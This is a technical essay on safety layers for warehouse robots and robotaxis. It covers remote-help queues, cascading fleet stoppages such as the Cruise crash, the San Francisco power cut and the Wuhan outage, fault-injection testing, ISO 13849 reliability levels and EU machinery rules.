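Operators usually look after several vehicles. Waymo has about 70 people on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person, but the ratio is hard to judge because none of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. If each request took 30 s, 70 people working without a break could answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per car. They could handle fewer in practice because they need some idle time to answer promptly.

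In a warehouse, one supervisor might look after 20 robots, each of which needs help twice an hour for 45 s. The supervisor would be busy half the time, so nearly half of the requests would arrive while another robot was already getting help. A single blocked junction can also trigger many requests at once.

A remote operator can answer promptly and still be wrong. All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. The software should check a remote operator's answer as it would a planner's proposal. The check has to cover the relevant rule, which in this case was about school buses, not the distance to an obstacle.

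Evidence about other robots is scarce. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes takeover requests that give drone operators spoken information together with icons, and advises giving people enough time to process an explanation. There seem to be no takeover times for warehouse supervisors comparable to those for drivers. A manager could easily collect these times, because the robot can record when it sends a request, when someone opens it, when someone answers and whether the answer was right.

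### What the robot must do alone while it waits

The example robot can avoid most of the timing problem by stopping before it asks for help. If it has 3 m of clear aisle and may have to wait 7 s for an answer, the switching rule for slow checks limits it to about 0.37 m/s while it waits. If the wait could be 10 s, the limit falls to 0.26 m/s. Driving that slowly has little advantage over standing still, as with the slowest explanation checks.

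A robot can keep moving if it learns about the problem early. If another robot reports a blocked junction 48 m ahead, the example robot can send its request for help 30 s before it gets there and may never have to stop. If it has received no answer by the time it is 1.26 m from the junction, it brakes and waits. The robot should calculate the latest moment to begin braking itself, regardless of the supervisor's usual response time.

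A car on a motorway can't stop and wait, so it has to keep driving safely until the driver has real control, which may be well after they first touch the wheel. If nobody responds, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Several of the companies that answered Markey design their vehicles to do this, typically by pulling over, when they can't reach an operator in time. The simulated car in the experiment by Matsuo and colleagues switched off its automation at its limit, whether or not anyone had taken over. That was useful for testing drivers, but a real vehicle shouldn't do it.

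As with slow checks, the protective stop and override constraints stay active throughout, whatever the supervisor answers. An answer should also expire if the scene has changed. When the supervisor taps "continue", the robot should compare the current scene with the picture the supervisor saw, and ask again if someone has since walked into the aisle.

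## Keeping one stop or failure from causing others

A robot that stops and waits for an answer may be safe itself but still block an aisle that other robots or an ambulance crew need. In a cascading failure, one failure or the response to it causes further failures. An early error can pass through a robot's perception, planning and control. The fallback can also create a new hazard, or a shared cause can stop many robots at once.

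### An error that passes from perception to the motors

Suppose the example robot's wheels slip on a wet floor, and the robot overestimates the distance it has travelled by 0.5 m. Planning and control both work as designed, but the planner starts the turn into a side aisle 0.5 m too early, and the controller follows the planned path precisely into the end of a shelf.

A protective stop breaks this chain because the scanner measures the distance to the shelf directly, without using the position estimate. An override constraint that relies on that estimate can make things worse. If the speed limit is 0.8 m/s up to the end of the shelf, the robot starts to speed up 0.5 m too soon. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it is back at 1.6 m/s by about the end of the shelf, where a person might step out.

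An error is also harder to trace once it has passed through several stages. *Physical AI* gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have used an outdated position for the cup, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. Each cause needs a different remedy. If the robot just tries again, it may knock the cup to the floor, and the original plan will no longer work. A closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot is holding the cup, so a validator should check for separate evidence, such as the cup's weight, before it approves the next step.

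The Cruise crash of October 2023 began with a chain of events that the consultancy Exponent reconstructed in a technical analysis, published with Cruise's investigation report (Cruise, 2024). The robotaxi had tracked a pedestrian for 35 seconds when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan had showed that they might collide, but the software checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's own path. The Nissan threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and the software tracked her only intermittently from then on.

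The robotaxi braked anyway because it detected that something, whatever it was, occupied the space ahead. A check like this can catch an error that the object classifier has missed, but here it came too late. The software sent the braking command 0.25 s before the impact, and the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had been commanded to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 s before the impact. Koopman (2024) therefore argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car could have stopped in time. Exponent doubts that a human driver could have.

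### How pulling over made the crash worse

The fallback then created a new hazard. The table combines times from the two accounts.

| Time after the impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software registers a collision, but on the car's side instead of its front |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
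| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph |

The software misjudged the location of the impact because the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact with a person, but it was meant to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact.

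The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software looked for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact. According to Exponent, better pedestrian recognition would not have changed the response, because the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

One fallback extended the chain of failures, but another, a check on wheel speeds, broke it. The check couldn't identify the trapped woman, but it detected that the car wasn't moving normally. Without it, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m), according to Koopman. The "immediate stop" it triggered took three seconds, and Koopman points out that it was really a gradual stop.

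Cruise later recalled the software. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the defect was that the collision system could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still.

### What the car needed to know before it moved again

A car that has just hit something needs to answer several questions before it moves:

- Where is everyone it was tracking just before the impact? The pedestrian had disappeared from the software's list of tracked objects, and it had no record of her walking away.
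- Can its sensors cover the places where a person might be? The laser sensors couldn't see under the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't track them.
- Is it more dangerous to stay? The car was on a city street with a 25 mph limit, next to another stopped car.

The missing pedestrian alone was a good reason for the car to stay where it was. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, and one later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps, so the car would probably have had to wait only briefly.

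This check would also keep a car that has only hit a traffic cone stopped in its lane until somebody looked at the pictures. That may take ten seconds on a quiet evening but much longer when hundreds of cars need help.

Cruise's first company-wide message that the car had dragged the pedestrian came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. In the meantime, any other Cruise car with the same software could have made the same mistake.

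### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

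Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, which also licenses robotaxi services, a timeline of the day:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope well |
| about 3 p.m. | Waymo calls some cars back because its own facilities are losing power |
| about 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| about 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of its cars |

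Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The county transport authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

A few badly placed cars mattered more to the emergency services than the total number. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo's hotline for emergency crews was also overloaded, and one response took almost an hour. The mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios'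 *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Asking for confirmation is also a last-resort layer. It can stop a single car from misreading a junction, but when hundreds of cars ask for the same reason, they queue in the middle of the road while they wait for a reply.

### How quickly a queue grows

Suppose 1,000 warehouse robots each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a person 30 s on average. That is 30,000 s of work an hour, enough to keep 8.3 people busy. Nine people could just keep up, but if requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, three quarters of the requests would wait, for an average of 45 s. With 12 people, fewer than one in five would wait, for an average of about 8 s.

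If a power cut multiplies the requests by ten, the robots make 10,000 requests an hour. The 12 people can clear only 1,440 an hour, so the backlog grows by 8,560 an hour.

The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because there are only 1,000 robots and a waiting robot makes no new requests. It levels off when the robots still moving make 1,440 requests an hour. At ten requests an hour each, that is 144 robots moving and 856 standing still.

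| Time since the power cut | Robots waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min | about 480 | 20 min |
| 15 min | about 790 | 33 min |
| 30 min | about 850 | 35 min |

After the power returns, the 12 people still need about 65 minutes to clear the backlog if every moving robot goes back to one request an hour. To keep up during the power cut, the warehouse would have needed at least 84 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

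In the calculation, more than 90% of the robots that will end up waiting are already waiting after 15 minutes, which leaves little time to react. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after its cars' requests began to surge. The calculation isn't a model of San Francisco, because Waymo hasn't published how many requests its cars made.

### More fleet stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of stopped robotaxis at 100 or more.

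Some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, and several rear-end collisions occurred, according to TechNode (2026). Nobody was hurt, but some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. TechNode reports that the cars' emergency call buttons failed. At least one must have worked, because a passenger quoted by FintecDaily (2026) got through within seconds, then opened the door and walked away.

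The police blamed a "system failure". Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. One passenger heard an automated message about a "network issue", according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Ifeng's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. In early September, Baidu still hadn't published the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily.

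If the explanation is right, each car's fallback worked as its designers intended. A wireless emergency stop should halt the robot when the signal disappears, but a car that can drive without the cloud doesn't have to stop when it loses its connection. It could refuse new passengers and drive on to a safe place to park.

The Next Web (2026) calls this kind of event correlated failure. Suppose each of a warehouse's 1,000 robots stands still 1% of the time, independently of the others. About ten are then standing still at any moment, and almost never more than 25. If they stand still 1% of the time because a shared server fails, the average is the same, but all 1,000 stop together for a total of 14 minutes a day. The San Francisco power cut also disrupted the city's trains, so The Next Web goes too far in saying that conventional transport has nothing comparable.

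Waiting can itself cause a failure. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road. They held up traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. If the example robot has 200 Wh left and its computer and sensors use 100 W, it can wait for two hours, but then it can't drive away. It should leave for a parking place while it still has enough charge to get there.

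### Separate sensors and power

Little experimental evidence shows how well any remedy contains a cascade. Researchers inject faults into robots, as Jäger and colleagues did, but usually into one machine at a time. The figures from San Francisco and Wuhan come from accidents, with no similar fleet for comparison. Most of the benefits and drawbacks therefore have to be estimated.

Separate parts keep one fault from disabling several layers. *AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a 22 kg research car of the same name that has one set of batteries for the motor and chassis electronics and another battery for the computer. The relay that stops the car is in the chassis, and the car uses three kinds of radio link. If the computer's battery dies, a person can still steer the car out of the way by remote control.

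Redundant parts add weight and cost, and they can cause more false stops. If each of two independent scanners falsely stops a robot once every 100 hours on average, and either can trigger the stop, the robot stops falsely about once every 50 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would have 20 false stops an hour, compared with 10 if each robot had one scanner.

The building's power supply also needs attention. In San Francisco, the same power cut put out the traffic lights and affected Waymo's own facilities. During a power cut in a warehouse, the robots would keep running on their batteries, but the wireless access points and the supervisors' screens would go off unless they had backup power.

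### Stop zones

A stop zone limits a stop to the robots in one part of the building. ISO 13850 uses the term "span of control" for the area that an emergency stop button covers. Suppose a person has to look at each robot and press its restart button, which takes a minute. Twelve people would need about 83 minutes to restart a warehouse fleet of 1,000 robots, but only about 8 minutes to restart one zone of 100.

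A zone that is too small is dangerous because someone who presses a button expects it to stop the robot they are looking at. The zone therefore has to cover every robot within sight of the button. It also has to begin before the area it protects. The example robot needs 1.26 m to stop, including clearance, so if its position estimate may be wrong by 0.5 m, the border should be about 1.8 m out from that area. A robot that can't tell which zone it is in should stop.

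The stop can also spread through traffic. If ten robots a minute normally enter a zone and it closes for five minutes, 50 robots collect at its border and may block the next zone. The traffic software should hold robots bound for the closed zone where they are or reroute them.

Each zone needs a controller that can keep working by itself, because zones that exist only on a map won't contain a fault in a shared server. Engineers can also install new software in one zone first, so that a faulty update reaches, for example, 100 robots instead of 1,000. The drawback is that the old and new versions have to work side by side for a while.

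### Deciding locally when help is slow

Since the power cut, Waymo has added a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars there get more information about the situation and request fewer confirmations. In the warehouse calculation, 12 people could keep up if a similar feature removed at least 86% of the requests.

An instruction that applies to many robots also gives them a new shared cause of failure. A supervisor who wrongly marks a junction as clear misleads every robot that reaches it. The mark should therefore expire after a few minutes unless someone renews it, and each robot should still check for cross traffic itself.

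A draft Chinese national standard, finished in June 2026, would require automated cars to handle a situation by themselves when the connection is unstable or remote help fails, according to ifeng. This costs more than a fallback that stops the car where it is, because the car needs enough sensors and computing power to reach a good place to stop without help.

A robot shouldn't treat a lack of reply as permission. If it has asked whether it may cross a junction and nobody replies within a minute, it should choose an action that needs no approval, such as backing into an empty bay that its sensors can check. A robot that has touched someone still has to stay where it is.

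### Limiting repeated requests

Software that repeats unanswered requests can make a queue much worse. If each of the 856 waiting robots repeats its request every two minutes, and each repeat appears as a new task, the robots add 25,680 tasks an hour. The 12 people would spend most of their time on duplicates.

Each robot should therefore have only one open request, which it updates when the situation changes and withdraws when the problem goes away. Requests with the same cause can be grouped, so that one person can respond for all the robots at a blocked junction. The risk is that one robot in the group needs a different response, for example because a person is lying in front of it.

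Urgent requests need to go first. With 12 people who each take 30 s per request, someone becomes free every 2.5 s on average, so a robot blocking an ambulance could get help almost at once even if the ordinary wait is 36 minutes. The other robots wait slightly longer. Priority works only while few requests have it, so the robot's software shouldn't mark every delay as urgent. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city officials after the power cut that it had created a triage system of this kind.

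An early alert also helps. Waymo now gets one when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. In the warehouse, requests would jump from 17 to 167 a minute, which a program could detect within a minute. If the supervisor stopped sending robots into the affected area two minutes after the power cut, about 240 would be waiting, compared with nearly 800 if the supervisor took 15 minutes. A false alert would mean some lost work while robots stayed out of the area.

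### Keeping the way clear for emergency crews

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a March 2026 hearing at which a city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. The city and Waymo agreed that emergency crews shouldn't have to move the cars themselves. City officials also expect Waymo to respect emergency geofences, which mark areas that the cars have to leave or avoid.

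A geofence needs a working radio link, which the emergency may have disabled. Robots should therefore choose a good waiting place before they ask for help. If the example robot is 0.8 m wide, stopping in the middle of a 2.4 m aisle leaves 0.8 m on either side, while waiting against the shelf leaves 1.6 m, enough for a stretcher. Looking for such a place takes a few seconds and isn't always possible, so staff also need to know how to release the brakes and push a robot aside.

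When a fire alarm sounds, robots should drive slowly out of the escape routes, with the protective stop active, and then switch off. If they all stopped immediately, some would block exits. Moving them adds some risk, because people will be hurrying through the same aisles.

### Restarting in batches

When San Francisco asked people to stay off the streets, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves so that they wouldn't add to the congestion. Restarts need to be staggered too. Suppose one in five of the 1,000 warehouse robots needs help when it restarts, and 12 people can answer 24 requests a minute. If all the robots start together, 200 requests arrive at once, and the last robot waits more than eight minutes. If 50 robots start each minute, only ten requests arrive each minute, which the 12 people can handle.

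Starting in batches takes about 20 minutes, which is longer than answering all 200 requests at once. But it keeps the robots from all meeting at the same junctions, and if the original fault is still there, only 50 robots stop again instead of 1,000. Supervisors should watch the first batch for a few minutes before releasing the second, and start with robots that won't block anyone if they fail again.

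Apollo Go's return to Wuhan followed a similar pattern but took much longer. The service stopped throughout the city on 1 April, and regulators paused new robotaxi licences across mainland China, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. In August, the cars reappeared in a few outer districts, away from the busiest roads. FintecDaily reports that some users there got a ride, but in one district the app accepted orders and no car came.

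## Testing and approving the safety layers

A regulator who has to decide whether a fleet may return to the road needs evidence that its safety layers work, and so does a manager who wants to restart 1,000 warehouse robots. Engineers can produce that evidence in six steps:

1. List the hazards, including those that arise when nothing has broken.
2. State what each layer must do about each hazard, and how fast.
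3. Set how reliable each layer has to be.
4. Inject faults, such as a dead sensor or a late message, and check the response.
5. Measure how the robot performs in normal work, including its false stops.
6. Repeat the tests after every software change.

### From a list of hazards to runtime checks

The Amazon Robotics proposal that Negri presented in March 2026 covers the first two steps in detail. It uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which engineers look for parts that could break and for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation.

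Negri starts with losses, such as an injured worker, and traces them back to hazards, such as a robot moving fast near a person. Negri then lists nine unsafe commands or updates, such as a stop command that never comes, comes too late or lasts too long. For each one, Negri works out the possible causes and sets requirements that a program or a test can check.

| Possible cause | Requirement | Planned test |
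|---|---|---|
| A passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 ms, and a person steps into the blind spot | With one type of sensor out of action, the robot still detects people in at least 99% of scenarios | Simulated sensor failures |
| The lighting changes, and detection accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months | The robot slows to 0.5 m/s or less within 2 s | Fault injection |
| Someone moves a stack of pallets, and the robot misjudges its position by more than 0.2 m | The position error stays below 0.2 m 99% of the time | Comparison with the true position |
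| The perception software becomes confident again, and the robot sets off with a person 0.8 m away | At least 95% of interventions work, and fewer than 2% create a new hazard | Review of what happened after each intervention |

A separate supervisor program would run the checks while the robot works. It could change the robot's operating mode, slow it down or stop it, whereas the existing software can only let the robot continue or trigger an emergency stop.

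A list of broken parts would miss several of these causes. In another of Negri's scenarios, workers wear yellow vests that don't match the perception model's training data. Every component works, but the robot may not stop for the workers.

Engineers should check each requirement against the robot's braking. Negri limits the speed to 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m. If a person walks towards the example robot at 1.6 m/s, the first limit is strict enough, because the robot needs 1.87 m to stop, including its clearance. The second is too loose, because the robot would stop 0.12 m from the person instead of 0.3 m. The robot is also allowed 2 s to slow down. At full speed, it could travel almost 3.2 m in that time, so the protective stop has to work without waiting for the supervisor.

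Some of the targets are also modest. The perception software must detect 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, which permits 1,000 misses. In a warehouse with 100 interventions a day, a 2% limit on new hazards would permit almost two a day.

The proposal was still in development, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with ten robots or the six-month trial with 120, so the percentages are targets rather than results. Negri says the existing perception software already meets the 98% requirement through extensive training. However, accuracy drops to 91.7% in the lighting scenario, which is a reason to doubt that the software would continue to meet it.

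### How reliable a stop has to be

ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, assigns each safety function a performance level from a to e based on its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. The last column applies these levels to 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year, or 5 million hours in total.

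| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 50–500 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 15–50 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 5–15 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0.5–5 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.05–0.5 |

Designers choose the level based on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. The example robot could break a leg, and people work near it all day, but they can usually step aside. The standard's method calls for level d in that case, or level e if the aisle is too narrow for people to step aside.

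By the figures in MiR's manual, a fleet of this size would have about 0.3 emergency stop failures a year, 3.7 failures of the scanners' detection of people, and 21 failures of the manual stop button. The emergency stop has a low enough failure probability for level e, yet MiR lists it as level d. The level also depends on how the circuit is built, how many of its faults the self-tests detect, and whether one cause could disable both of its channels.

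A failed emergency stop leads to an injury only if someone needs it before anyone has found the fault, so five failures a year don't mean five injuries. How long a fault stays hidden matters as much as how often faults occur.

### Why a learned monitor has no such figure

Engineers can calculate a relay's failure rate because thousands of identical relays have worn out at random, whereas a learned monitor can fail without any part wearing out. If it misses a crouching person, it will probably miss the next one too, on every robot with the same software, so its failure rate depends mostly on how often people crouch in the warehouse. Negri points out that ISO 13849 and similar standards assume designers can specify a machine's behaviour in full, list its faults and validate it once, and that these assumptions don't hold for learned systems in large fleets.

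Counting failures in a trial takes too long. If a trial of n hours produces no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence.

| Trial without a dangerous failure | Robot-hours | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robots, 30 days | 7,200 | Less than one failure in 2,400 hours |
| 120 robots, six months | 525,600 | Less than one failure in 175,000 hours |
| 120 robots, almost three years | 3 million | Less than one failure in a million hours |

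The first two rows match Amazon's planned trials if the robots run day and night. Only the last row reaches the minimum for level d, and a software update before then would restart the count.

A detection percentage is no substitute for an hourly failure rate. If a person comes within the example robot's stopping distance once an hour and the monitor misses 2% of these cases, it misses 0.02 cases an hour, which is 20,000 times the highest rate that level d permits.

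Designers usually deal with this by leaving the learned monitor out of the calculation. A conventional scanner, a safety controller and brakes have to reach level d without it, and the monitor is only allowed to make the robot more cautious. Zhong and colleagues divide the work in the same way, so retraining their learned ranking can't loosen the fixed rules of the override constraint. The constraint takes 14 ms on the robot's own computer, while a complete decision with the learned ranking takes a median of 590 ms. The example robot would travel 0.02 m in 14 ms and 0.94 m in 590 ms.

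The fixed rules cover only the hazards engineers wrote into them. Zhong and colleagues list hazards their constraint would miss, such as a transparent obstacle, a load that changes the braking distance, and a person who steps in after the check.

When a learned score triggers an intervention, its probabilities should at least be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the actions given a 70% risk would end in a collision. Zhong and colleagues trained their collision predictor with and without a calibration step. The two versions ranked risky actions above safe ones almost equally well (AUROC 0.88 and 0.87), but their probabilities were off by an average of 4 percentage points with calibration and 14 without. Even a 4-point error is too large for a robot that should stop when the risk exceeds 2.7%, the threshold in the earlier example. Calibration can also fail in a new building or under different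 lighting, so it needs checking at each site.

### Injecting faults

A fault injection test has to state in advance what the robot must do. For the example robot at full speed, the list might begin like this:

| Injected fault | Required response | Longest travel |
|---|---|---|
| Planner commands 2.0 m/s | Override constraint sends 1.6 m/s, and the robot drives on | – |
| Laser scanner goes dead | Protective stop | 0.96 m |
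| Fallback validator freezes just after an approval | Fallback controller brakes when the next approval is missing | 1.12 m |
| Power fails completely | Spring-applied brakes stop the robot | 0.64 m |
| Position estimate is wrong by 0.5 m near a shelf | Protective stop, at least 0.3 m from the shelf | 0.96 m |

The limits for the scanner and the power failure are based on two assumptions, that the electronics detect a dead scanner as quickly as an obstacle and that the brakes close at once. A test will check both assumptions. Timing should start when the engineer injects the fault, not when the software reports it, and stop when the robot stands still.

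Engineers should inject each fault at random moments, because the delay is longest when a fault occurs just after a check has finished. They should repeat the tests with the heaviest load on the most slippery floor, and combine faults that could share a cause, such as a power cut that also disables the radio. If the robot responds correctly 300 times in a row, it probably fails to respond less than 1% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the one for level d, because fault injection tests the response to a fault that has already happened, while the performance level also takes into account how rarely faults happen.

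The tests should be repeated even when only the planner changes. With a new planner, the robot may drive closer to shelves or brake later, so the other layers have to act in situations that the old tests didn't include. A short set of automated tests can run after every change, followed by the full set on a real robot if the change affects perception, braking or any safety layer. Each result should include the software version so that engineers can tell which robots it applies to.

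### What to report together

No single number can show that the layers work, because a designer can improve almost any of them by making another worse. A useful report therefore contains at least these:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Share of staged hazards in which no layer acted in time |
| False stops | Stops without a hazard, per hour and per kilometre |
| Time to safe state | From the start of the hazard to standstill: median, slowest 1% and longest |
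| Use of each fallback | How often the robot slowed, stopped, reversed or replanned |
| Calls to people | Requests per hour, and the time until a correct answer |
| Work done | Tasks completed and distance driven |

Missed hazards are the hardest to count because a robot that fails to detect a person has no record of that person. Testers have to stage hazards with dummies or compare the robot's logs with footage from a separate camera.

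The share of missed hazards also means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Zhong and colleagues set each collision predictor's threshold to catch 90% of collisions in one dataset. They report that, in another dataset, their own predictor missed 14% of collisions and random guessing missed 88%. Random guessing with such a threshold should miss only about 10%, because it would flag nine out of ten actions, harmless or not. Something in the comparison is therefore wrong or unexplained, so its error rates are weak evidence.

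The tests of complete tasks are more informative. Several versions of the system each ran through 600 simulated episodes. The last column divides the share of episodes with a collision by the share of tasks completed.

| Version | Tasks completed | Collision | Stuck | Person stepped in | Collisions per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 33 |
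| Override constraint only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 7 |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 15 |
| Override constraint, action chosen at random | 31% | 7% | 22% | 29% | 23 |
| Override constraint and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 5 |

The robot that chose at random had a slightly lower collision rate (7%) than the one with only the learned ranking (9%), although the difference could be chance. But it completed about half as many tasks, got stuck more than twice as often, and had more collisions per completed task. The override constraint by itself prevented most collisions, but the robot got stuck in 17% of episodes instead of 12%.

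The same thing can happen in a warehouse. Suppose the example robot drives 20 km a day and hits a shelf once every ten days. After an update, it stops so often that it drives only 10 km a day and hits a shelf once every 20 days. It now has half as many collisions per day, but still one every 200 km. The warehouse will have as many collisions as before if it buys a second robot to make up for the lost work.

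### Stops that nobody tests and guards that people bypass

An emergency stop may go unused for years. Suppose its circuit develops faults at the highest rate level d permits, one in a million hours, and the robot's self-tests don't detect them. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, a yearly test would leave an average of 2.5 robots with a dead emergency stop. A monthly test would reduce that to about 0.2. If nobody tested the stops, about 49 robots would have a dead one after ten years. Monthly testing would take about 17 hours of work a month at one minute per robot.

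From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require manufacturers to enable users to test safety functions where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed. It will also require that guards and protective devices not be easy to bypass.

People bypass safety layers that get in the way of their work. In 2006, the German accident insurers' association HVBG estimated that people had tampered with more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least some of the time. On a warehouse robot, a worker might leave a maintenance mode switched on because it mutes the scanner. If the worker has to clear ten false stops in a shift and each takes five minutes, muting the scanner saves 50 minutes. Frequent false stops are therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance, and punishing workers without reducing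 the false stops is unlikely to solve it.

The robot's logs can reveal some bypasses. If a robot that usually makes ten protective stops a day makes none for a week on the same route, someone should inspect its scanner.

### What injury records leave out

Good figures on robot injuries are scarce. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen searched the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022.

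| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in place | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

The true numbers are probably much higher. Employers have to report only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, and the database leaves out many workplaces in states that run their own safety programmes. OSHA estimated in 2016 that employers might be failing to report half or more of the severe injuries covered by the rule. The reports also don't include how many hours the robots had worked, so nobody can use them to calculate an injury rate or compare robots with and without learned planners.

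EU countries must send the European Commission accident data on certain categories of machinery every five years, starting in July 2025. The categories include devices that detect people and safety components that learn. The data would be more useful if companies also recorded the robot's operating hours, distance travelled and software version, and which safety layers acted. Companies should record the same details for near misses, because there are more of them to learn from.

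### Legal duties and dates

Several sets of rules are changing at once. Their status in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Rules | Status |
|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery in the EU, including human oversight | The Commission has to add them to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
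| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Not yet in force; counts as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless too many countries object |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Dealers can keep selling products that were lawfully on the market before the changeover. Manufacturers need an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation's definitions don't include that phrase, so it's unclear whether it covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. A conventional device that detects people falls into a less strict category, and its manufacturer can do the assessment if it follows the recognised standards.

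An autonomous mobile robot must either work in a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles that could create a risk, and some robots will need both. It must carry out its safety functions by itself even when a remote supervisor gives it orders. If the robot needs a remote supervisory function, the supervisor may use it only to stop or start the robot or move it to a safe position. Rerouting a robot at a blocked junction may go beyond those limits.

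A robot must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active. A fault in a shared supervision server would therefore have to stop the whole fleet. Manufacturers will need to ensure that the robots stop somewhere harmless, and a backup server would make such stops rarer.

The robot must also keep logs of interventions and new safety software versions available for five years. If it has self-evolving behaviour, it must keep data on its software's safety-related decisions available for one year. National authorities can request both sets of records to check that the robot meets the rules.

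The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A stop button would therefore not be enough if the overseer could not tell that something was wrong.

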